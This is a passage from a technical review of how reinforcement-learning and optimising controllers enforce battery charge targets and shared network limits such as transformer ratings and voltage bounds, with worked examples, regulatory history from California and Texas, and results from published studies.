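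The guarantee depends on the forecasts, because Eichelbeck and colleagues assumed that forecast errors stay within known bounds. They also assumed that the batteries are large enough for the hour, and they left out losses in the wiring. A sudden load outside the forecast range could leave the household without power even though every check had passed.

### The probability of ending within a band

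If nothing enforces a floor, the grid operator can still try to estimate a battery's end state. Tapia and Dvorkin (2026), in *Reachability Guarantees for Energy Arbitrage*, calculate the probability that a battery trading on price ends the day within a required band. Their requirement is a chance constraint, meaning it must hold with at least a chosen probability, here 90%.

The battery stores 10 MWh without losses, and each hour it charges at 2 MW, discharges at 2 MW or does nothing. The controller is a fixed rule, with no neural network. It buys when the price falls below one threshold and sells when the price rises above another, up to a set number of purchases and sales. Every hour, it recalculates both thresholds from the range of prices forecast for the rest of the day.

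An assumed price distribution gives the probability of each action in each hour. The method lists the possible sequences of actions, removes those that would overfill or overdraw the battery, and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. The probability that the battery ends in the band is the sum of the probabilities of the sequences that end there.

Tapia and Dvorkin tested this on six years of hourly prices from PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. The table compares the calculated probabilities with the share of real days on which the battery ended in the band.

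| Charge at the start | 5–7 MWh, calculated | 5–7 MWh, real days | 3–8 MWh, calculated | 3–8 MWh, real days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MWh | 48% | 1% | 58% | 9% |
| 3 MWh | 44% | 3% | 63% | 23% |
| 5 MWh | 42% | 20% | 65% | 44% |
| 7 MWh | 38% | 43% | 62% | 61% |
| 9 MWh | 35% | 44% | 67% | 60% |

No starting charge comes near 90%. The calculation is also far too optimistic for batteries that start low, because it treats each hour's price as independent. Real prices persist within a day, which makes large net changes in charge less likely than calculated.

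A related signal worked better as a warning. Each hour, the method recalculates the probability from the battery's actual charge and reports when it first reaches 90%. For a battery starting at 6 MWh, the probability reached 90% on 1,761 of 2,174 test days, and the battery ended between 5 and 7 MWh on 89.8% of those days. On the other 413 days, it never ended in that range. The battery therefore ended in range on 73% of all test days, more than any row of the table shows for this band, so the two tests are probably not directly comparable.

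Despite the low figures in the table, the battery can get from any charge to the 5–7 MWh band in at most three hours at 2 MWh an hour. Only prices are uncertain in this model, and a high price does not stop a battery from charging. A floor and a ceiling on the charge over the last three hours would have met the requirement every day, but would have forced some badly timed trades. Tapia and Dvorkin tested a rule that trades for profit and does not enforce the band.

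### Charge rules in California and Texas

Grid operators have tried to impose such floors from outside. Tapia and Dvorkin give two examples and date both to 2022, but official records differ.

California's grid operator had a minimum state-of-charge rule a year earlier. Its board approved the rule in April 2021 as a temporary measure for two summers, according to a memo to the board, *Decision on minimum state of charge extension* (McKenna, 2023). On days with a projected shortage, batteries under contract to support reliability had to keep enough energy for the discharge scheduled the day before. There were 6 such days in 2021 and 14 in 2022. The federal regulator accepted an extension for a third summer, until 30 September 2023 at the latest (FERC, 2023).

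The rule made up for a weakness that California's real-time market shared with one-step clipping. FERC had found that the market looked too few hours ahead to manage a battery's daily cycle, so it could use up charge in the afternoon that the grid would need in the evening. Storage operators generally opposed extending the rule and argued that it put them at a disadvantage. FERC's *Order on Tariff Revisions* (2023) covers the rule's replacement, under which the grid operator can order a battery to hold its charge and compensate the owner for missed sales.

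In Texas, the state regulator sent the proposed rule back in January 2024 and approved it on 11 April, and it took effect on 27 June, according to *NPRR1186*, the grid operator ERCOT's record of the proposal. By then the rule was much weaker. The trade publication RTO Insider's *NPRR1186* reports that the regulator had removed the language on state of charge and enforcement.

An earlier draft shows why the minimum stored energy should change with time. ERCOT's board was concerned about "stranded energy", which a battery holds but is not allowed to deliver in a shortage because doing so would take it below the minimum. ERCOT (2023) therefore proposed that the minimum for two reserve services should decline over time. A battery that must be able to deliver 1,000 kW until the end of the hour needs 1,000 kWh at the start, ignoring losses, but only 500 kWh halfway through. With a constant minimum,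 the battery could not deliver the other 500 kWh when the grid needed it.

### Penalties on the final state

The alternative is to let the policy break the requirement in training and subtract a penalty from the reward at the end of the day. This has the usual weaknesses of penalties, including that late ones are discounted. The learning algorithm also has to infer which of the day's 288 set-points caused the shortfall from a single number at midnight.

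In *Learning Reachability of Energy Storage Arbitrage*, Tapia, Castellano and colleagues (2025) trained a policy this way for a 10 MWh battery that starts at 5 MWh and should end between 5 and 7. The penalty grew with the square of the miss. They also offered a payment for ending trading early, to encourage the policy to preserve charge. On 438 test scenarios, the policy tended to finish with only 3 to 4 MWh. A second method, which trained a price forecast together with an optimisation, also replaced the requirement with a penalty and fell short by about the same amount.

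An optimisation with the band as a constraint ended at 5 MWh. Without the payment for stopping, it earned $98 a day, while the learned policy earned $161. Some of that difference probably came from selling energy the policy should have kept. Raising the penalty a hundredfold did not solve the problem. With payments of $5 and $10 an hour, the policy stopped trading in the first or second hour and made a loss.

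A penalty that starts before the deadline gives the policy more feedback. *Hierarchical RL-MPC for Demand Response Scheduling* (Bloor, Del Rio Chanona and Tsay, 2025) uses one for a simulated plant that separates nitrogen from air. The plant can make extra nitrogen when electricity is cheap and store it as a liquid, but its tank must be half full after 24 hours. From a chosen hour onwards, every step in which the tank is off target reduces the reward.

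Two learned controllers missed the target. One set four of the plant's variables directly and missed by a wide margin because it had produced too little in the first ten hours. The other set only the production rate and left the rest to a conventional controller, which brought it closer. Training lasted only 10,000 steps, or about 100 simulated days, so longer training might have helped.

The choice of hour is a compromise, because starting the penalty too early discourages the plant from using its storage and starting it too late leaves no time to refill the tank. An energy floor replaces this guess with a calculation from the equipment's capacity. Bloor and colleagues point out that their target is artificial, since a fuller or emptier tank might be better depending on the next day's prices and demand. If an end state only roughly represents the value of stored energy, a penalty or a direct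 estimate of that value may work better than a strict limit.

### Optimising controllers

An optimising controller can include the end state as one more constraint. It chooses all the day's set-points together, so it can sell in the evening and plan to buy the energy back before midnight. The optimiser in *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* chose 96 quarter-hour set-points at a time for a 200 kWh battery. To require that it end the day half full, an engineer would add a single line:

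E₉₆ ≥ 100 kWh

The study set no required end state. Each day started with the charge left from the day before, and energy remaining at midnight had no value in the plan. An optimiser that plans this way tends to empty the battery by the end of the day, which is a common reason for adding an end condition.

The target would hold even when the forecast was wrong, because the stored energy depends only on the battery's own set-points. An unexpected cloud changes how much the building buys from the grid, but the battery can still follow its schedule. The guarantee fails in the same cases as the one for the floor, such as an outage or a connection without enough spare capacity.

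The cost of an end condition depends on electricity prices around the deadline. In this study, electricity cost €0.20 per kWh in the evening peak and €0.09 from 22:00 to 08:00. Charging shortly before midnight cost the same as charging after it, so a midnight target would add almost no cost. With a 22:00 deadline, the example battery would have to hold back energy through the peak. If it had enough local demand to serve, holding back 1,000 kWh would forgo €190 of savings and avoid only €95 of night-time charging, a net cost of €95 a day.

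For this building, the optimiser was the better choice even without an end condition. It cut the annual bill by about a quarter, while the clipped learned policy raised it.

Learned controllers can outperform optimisers when forecasts are poor. In the outage experiment by Zhang, Eseye and colleagues, the learned policies scored 91% to 97% as high as an optimiser with perfect forecasts of wind and solar power. When the optimiser had to use imperfect forecasts, it still beat the policies at an expected error of 5%, but they overtook it at larger errors, up to 25%. The optimiser connected customers when the forecast was promising and had to cut them off again when the wind dropped, while the policies had learned in training how much to rely on the forecasts. The comparison included an optimiser with a fixed safety reserve, but none that planned for several possible forecasts at once.

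## Can limits shared by many devices be guaranteed in the same way?

Clipping each device's set-point separately guarantees only that each device stays within its own limits. Suppose three batteries like the example battery share a transformer rated at 2,000 kW. If each charges at 800 kW, all three are within their own limits, but together they draw 2,400 kW and overload the transformer by 20%. Similarly, if the connection agreement lets the batteries' combined power change by at most 400 kW per step, three individually permitted ramps of 200 kW add up to 600 kW and exceed that limit.

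A guarantee is still possible, but it takes coordination. The owners can divide the shared limit in advance, or a program that knows about all the devices can set their limits or set-points at every step. The nested shields in the village microgrid described earlier are one such program.

### One battery's interval depends on the others

If two of the batteries charge at 800 kW each, the third may charge at no more than 400 kW. If the other two are idle, it may charge at its full 1,000 kW. So its controller can't calculate the upper end of its permitted interval from its own measurements alone. Knowing the others' previous set-points isn't enough either, because all three choose their next set-points at the same moment.

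Voltage limits also require a model of the network. When power flows along a line to a battery that is charging, the voltage drops on the way by about:

ΔV ≈ (R · P + X · Q) / V

Here P is the power through the line and R is the line's resistance. Q is reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering energy on average, and X is the line's reactance, which determines how Q affects the voltage. If we ignore line losses, the formula follows from the power-flow equations in *A Constraint Enforcement Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Optimal Energy Storage Systems* (Hou, Salazar Duque and colleagues, 2023), which applies them to a network with five batteries and limits the voltage to within 5% of its nominal value.

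Suppose the three batteries are spaced along a 10 kV line instead of sharing a transformer. Each section of line has a resistance of 1 ohm, there is no reactive power, and nothing else is connected. The first section carries the power for all three batteries, the second for two and the third for one. With the set-points in kilowatts, the drop at the far end in volts is:

ΔV ≈ 0.1 · (u₁ + 2u₂ + 3u₃)

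A 5% limit allows a drop of 500 volts, but the drop reaches 600 volts when all three batteries charge at full power. If the two nearer batteries charge at full power, the farthest can charge at no more than 667 kW. If they are idle, it can charge at its full 1,000 kW, and the drop is only 300 volts. To calculate how much power the farthest battery can use, a controller needs the line's resistances, the batteries' positions and the other batteries' set-points.

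The earlier induction still works if one program decodes all the set-points together. If the last combination was legal and the limits haven't changed, repeating it is legal, so at least one legal combination always exists.

When limits move, there can again be no action that meets all of them, as with the factory described earlier. If homes and batteries share a fully loaded transformer and the homes' demand jumps by 500 kW, the batteries have to cut their net draw by 500 kW at once, but their shared ramp-rate limit allows a cut of only 400 kW.

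### Fixed shares

The simplest remedy is to give each battery a third of every shared limit. Each battery then has power bounds of −667 and 667 kW and a ramp-rate limit of 133 kW per step, which it enforces with the ordinary decoding. If all three stay within their shares, total power stays within ±2,000 kW and the total ramp rate within 400 kW per step, so the batteries don't need to communicate.

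Fixed shares waste capacity. When one battery is idle, the other two can use only 1,333 kW between them, which leaves a third of the transformer's capacity unused. About 96% of the set-point combinations within the batteries' own power bounds meet the transformer's limit, but only 30% also stay within the fixed shares.

Shares can also enforce a voltage limit, but someone has to calculate them from the network model. On the 10 kV line, limiting each battery to 833 kW would work, and so would limiting the nearer two to 1,000 kW each and the farthest to 667 kW.

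Fixed shares are even more wasteful when other customers use the same transformer. If homes on it draw up to 800 kW on winter evenings, the batteries can safely share only 1,200 kW, or 400 kW each. They would have to keep to that limit even at three in the morning, when the homes draw less.

### Limits that the grid operator recalculates

The grid operator can avoid some of this waste by calculating new limits every few minutes and sending them to each site. In January 2026, PJM proposed a version of this for large new customers, who could connect sooner if they accepted cuts when the grid is under stress. In *Battery-Assisted Operation of Hyperscale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage Interconnection Practices*, Lu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) simulated a data centre on these terms, with 250 MW of computing equipment and a battery that could store 400 MWh and charge or discharge at 400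 MW.

Every 15 minutes, the simulated grid operator used other customers' demand and the ratings of the transmission lines to work out how much power the site could draw or export. The site received only the resulting numbers, so it didn't need a model of the network. Its exchange with the grid could change by at most 150 MW per interval.

The operator's limit sometimes fell to zero. In one forecast for a congested day, the data centre had to shut down for 31 of the 96 intervals without the battery, but for only 4 with it. Over a simulated month, the battery reduced the days on which the site failed to finish its promised computing work from 17 to 5. When the site could not meet both the grid limits and its computing schedule, the controller cut the computing.

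That controller was an optimiser, but a learned policy could use the same limits as its power bounds. The guarantee would then depend on the operator ensuring that the network is safe if every site obeys its limits, and on each site obeying its own.

The operator also has to lower the limits slowly enough. If the data centre is drawing 250 MW when its limit falls to zero, its ramp-rate limit lets it drop only to 100 MW in the next interval. The battery can't help, because both limits apply to the site's total exchange with the grid.

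### Projecting all the commands together

If one program controls all the batteries, it can let them use the whole transformer. The policy returns a desired power pᵢ for each battery. The program then finds the set-points that minimise

(u₁ − p₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)² + (u₃ − p₃)²

while meeting every limit. This is the projection described earlier, applied to several devices at once. If the policy asks for 800 kW from each battery, each gets 667 kW. If it asks for 1,000, 900 and 300 kW, the total is 200 kW too high, so each battery gives up 67 kW.

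A voltage limit divides the reduction unequally. On the 10 kV line, a request for full power from all three batteries becomes 929, 857 and 786 kW, from nearest to farthest. The farthest battery loses three times as much power as the nearest because each kilowatt from it has three times the effect on the voltage. If the batteries have different owners, the owner of the farthest one may object.

*Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (Chen, Donti and colleagues, 2021) tested projection on a simulated network with 21 solar plants. Once a second, the policy chose the active and reactive power of every plant's inverter, and the program projected all the commands together. The projection is differentiable, so training can calculate gradients through it. An earlier section described how projection affects learning.

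The neural network started with random weights and learned while it ran through a week of measured data. No voltage went outside its limits in any of the 604,800 steps. Under a standard rule used for comparison, in which each inverter adjusts its reactive power according to its local voltage, voltages went outside their limits 22.3% of the time, mostly around noon. The standard rule never reduced solar output, whereas the projection had to curtail some.

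The neural network and the projection were also fast, together taking about 13 milliseconds per step. An optimisation with the full power-flow equations took 1.02 seconds, slightly longer than the step itself.

The guarantee comes from the network model. Chen, Donti and colleagues used a linear approximation like the voltage formula above, with a known bound on its error, and tightened the voltage limits by that bound. This tightening wastes some solar energy. After a day of learning, the policy curtailed almost as little as possible under the approximate model, but an optimisation with the full equations could let voltages get closer to the real limit and curtail less.

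The nearest legal command may also be a poor one, especially early in training, when the policy's requests are close to random. In *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning*, Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues (2023) therefore switch to a simple hand-written rule when the nearest legal command is too far from the request. In their simulation of a site with several heat sources, an untrained policy with projection alone achieved 86.1% of the performance of a trained policy without projection. Adding the rule raised this to 92.4%.

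### Searching for the best legal command

A program can search for the command within the limits that has the highest estimated value, instead of correcting the policy's command. Some training algorithms already produce this estimate with the critic, the second network described earlier. After training, the program discards the policy and uses a solver to maximise the critic's output subject to the limits.

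The solver can handle the critic because each of its units does a simple calculation. A unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number h and passes on h if it is positive, or zero otherwise. For a unit whose output is y, one can write this as:

h = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

A yes-or-no variable forces either y or s to be zero. If h is 5, then y is 5 and s is 0. If h is −5, then y is 0 and s is 5. The whole critic becomes a set of linear equations with one yes-or-no variable per unit, and the solver can add the devices' limits to the same problem.

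*Optimal Energy System Scheduling Using A Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Hou, Vergara and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to three generators, a battery, solar panels and a 30 kW grid connection. Supply had to equal demand every hour, and the generators could change their power by at most 100 or 200 kW between hours. Clipping each device's set-point separately can't enforce this balance, because nearly every combination of individually allowed set-points leaves supply and demand unequal.

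Over 30 test days, the method met the balance exactly and cost 13.7% more than an optimisation with perfect foresight. Three ordinary learned policies missed the balance and cost 31.5% to 52.4% more than perfect foresight. The solver needed 17 seconds of computing time, compared with 4 to 5 seconds for the ordinary policies.

Sometimes no legal command exists for the solver to find. In this system, the generators can add at most 400 kW in an hour, the battery 200 kW by going from full charging to full discharging, and the grid connection 60 kW, for a total of 660 kW. If demand net of solar power rises by more than that in an hour, no legal command can balance supply and demand.

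Hou, Salazar Duque and colleagues applied the method to five batteries on a simulated distribution network, with a new set-point every 15 minutes. They trained policies using three standard algorithms and a penalty for voltage violations. For two of the algorithms, they compared the policy with a solver that used the same kind of critic. The table gives the results on 30 test days.

| Training algorithm | Used in operation | Steps with a voltage violation | Cost above perfect foresight | Computing time |
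|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Policy | 33 | 28.5% | 16 s |
| TD3 | Critic and solver | 0 | 13.2% | 57 s |
| DDPG | Policy | 45 | 34.3% | 16 s |
| DDPG | Critic and solver | 0 | 10.4% | 43 s |
| SAC | Critic and solver | 0 | 19.3% | 57 s |

The solver eliminated the violations and reduced costs. Hou, Salazar Duque and colleagues attribute the lower costs to the solver finding the critic's highest-valued command, which the policy network only approximates. But the critic's estimates can be wrong, and the solver will then choose a command that meets the limits but costs more than it should.

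The method's guarantee covers only the limits in the solver's problem. In the battery study, these include voltage but not the current in each line, so the batteries could still overload a line. The guarantee also doesn't cover training. While the critic was learning, both studies penalised violations but didn't prevent them, so training should be done in a simulator.

### A formula instead of a solver

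Linear mapping places one battery's output inside its permitted interval without a solver. The gauge map does the same for several devices at once. Tabas (2024) develops it in *Data-Driven Constrained Control for Power Systems* for devices that help keep a grid's frequency steady.

The map needs a starting point u₀, a combination of set-points strictly inside every limit. Write w for the change from u₀, and write each limit as Fᵢ · w ≤ gᵢ, where gᵢ is the room left at u₀. For the transformer, Fᵢ · w is the sum of the three changes. The network returns one squashed output per battery, each between −1 and 1. If v is the list of these outputs, the map calculates:

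γ(v) = the largest value of (Fᵢ · v) / gᵢ over all limits

w = v · max|vⱼ| / γ(v)

u = u₀ + w

If every output is zero, w is zero. Otherwise, the map keeps the direction of v and changes only its length. An output whose largest entry is 0.5 goes halfway from u₀ to the edge of the legal set, whatever its direction.

Scaling a list of changes scales γ by the same factor, so γ(w) equals max|vⱼ|, which is at most 1. Every Fᵢ · w is therefore at most gᵢ, so every limit holds.

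Suppose the three batteries were each charging at 667 kW, so the transformer was at its limit. That combination can't be u₀ because it leaves no room below the limit. Reducing every set-point by 10%, to 600 kW, works. The table shows the result for several outputs, where 1 stands for the value that tanh approaches.

| Squashed outputs | Set-points (kW) | Total (kW) | Limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
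| 0, 0, 0 | 600, 600, 600 | 1,800 | None |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 633, 633, 633 | 1,900 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 667, 667, 667 | 2,000 | Transformer |
| 1, 0, 0 | 800, 600, 600 | 2,000 | Transformer |
| 1, −1, 0 | 733, 467, 600 | 1,800 | Second battery's ramp-rate limit |
| −1, −1, −1 | 533, 533, 533 | 1,600 | Shared ramp-rate limit |

A battery can use more of the shared capacity when others use less, which fixed shares don't allow. The calculation needs only a few multiplications and a division for each limit. However, with this u₀, outputs of zero let the power drift towards idle, much as linear mapping does near a power bound.

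Tabas's frequency problem is harder because the limits apply to the generators' future speeds and angles, so the map must keep the system in a robust version of the control-invariant set described earlier. A linear controller known to be safe supplies u₀. The guarantee holds only if the grid model and the limits are linear and disturbances stay within a known range.

In a simulation with three generators and three controllable devices, the learned controller kept the generators' angle deviations within 0.1 radians throughout training and cost less to run than the linear controller. A policy trained with a penalty broke the limit early in training. It later appeared to have learned to obey the limit, but broke it again in a test.

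### When the network model is wrong

All these remedies except fixed shares of a simple total depend on a model of the network. If the resistances on the 10 kV line are 10% higher than in the model, a combination with a calculated voltage drop of 500 volts causes a drop of 550. To allow for that error, an engineer would have to lower the limit in the program to about 455 volts, which leaves less power for the batteries.

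The error bound of Chen, Donti and colleagues covers the difference between the linear formula and the full equations. It wouldn't cover a wrongly recorded cable or a switch that had moved some of the homes to another line.

A policy can learn to exploit small model errors, so they may not average out. In the simulation by Ceusters and colleagues, heat production had to match demand, and the projection used an imperfect model of the equipment. After training, the average imbalance was 2.3% to 2.5% of the range of demand, compared with 8.1% for a policy without projection.

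The researchers then let the program improve its model from data. The model's error fell from 3.64% to 1.14% for the heat pump and from 4.18% to 2.21% for the heat store, but the imbalance stayed at 2.5%. Producing too little heat saves money, so the policy operated at the limit wherever the model's error made that limit slightly too loose. Engineers should therefore base safety margins on the model's largest plausible error, since the policy may favor the situations where the error is large.

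### When a message doesn't arrive

Central control also fails if a device doesn't receive its command. Suppose the batteries charge at 800, 800 and 400 kW, and the program sends new set-points of 600, 800 and 600 kW. Both add up to 2,000 kW. If the first battery misses its command, it stays at 800 kW and the total rises to 2,200 kW.

The program can prevent this by adding one more limit:

max(u₁, u₁′) + max(u₂, u₂′) + max(u₃, u₃′) ≤ 2,000

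Here u₁′, u₂′ and u₃′ are the last set-points that the batteries confirmed. The transformer is then safe no matter which messages are lost, as long as a battery without a new command keeps its last set-point. Waiting for confirmation adds delay. In the example, the exchange takes two steps instead of one, because the first battery has to reduce its power and confirm this before the third may increase its power.

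Limits from a grid operator need a similar rule. A site that loses contact can safely keep its last limit only while the rest of the network stays the same. If other customers' demand may rise, the site should use the lower of its last limit and a limit that is safe in the worst case. Fixed shares can serve as this worst-case fallback.

The gauge map needs more information about the whole system than separate controllers usually have, so Tabas doesn't use it for buildings that share a voltage limit but want to keep their data private. Tabas instead trains their controllers with penalties designed to limit the probability or average severity of violations, which is a weaker guarantee than the gauge map provides.

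### Shared limits in current benchmarks

Recent benchmarks often enforce some device limits directly and leave network-wide limits to the training algorithm. In Pan and colleagues' task with twelve devices on one network, each device has its own policy, which observes the device's state, the voltage at its own and neighbouring connection points, and a brief summary of voltages across the network. The simulator treats violations of the shared limits and of the devices' own limits as separate costs, which the algorithm can try to reduce.

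Their 54-generator task shows how much an algorithm can achieve this way. The simulator enforces the generators' ramp-rate limits at every step but treats overloaded lines and insufficient reserve capacity as costs. The table compares a policy trained only to reduce operating costs with one trained by the Lagrangian method.

| | Trained on operating cost only | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost per day | £1.58 million | £3.50 million |
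| Rate of line overloads | 36% | 6% |
| Rate of reserve shortfalls | 7% | 0% |
| Line overloads with line ratings cut by 15% | 49% | 16% |
| Line overloads with demand raised by 15% | 41% | 9% |

The Lagrangian method eliminated the reserve shortfalls and most of the overloads, but more than doubled the operating cost. It also left more overloads when conditions were harder than in training. Pan and colleagues' cautious baseline, which kept all 54 generators on, cost £4.34 million a day.
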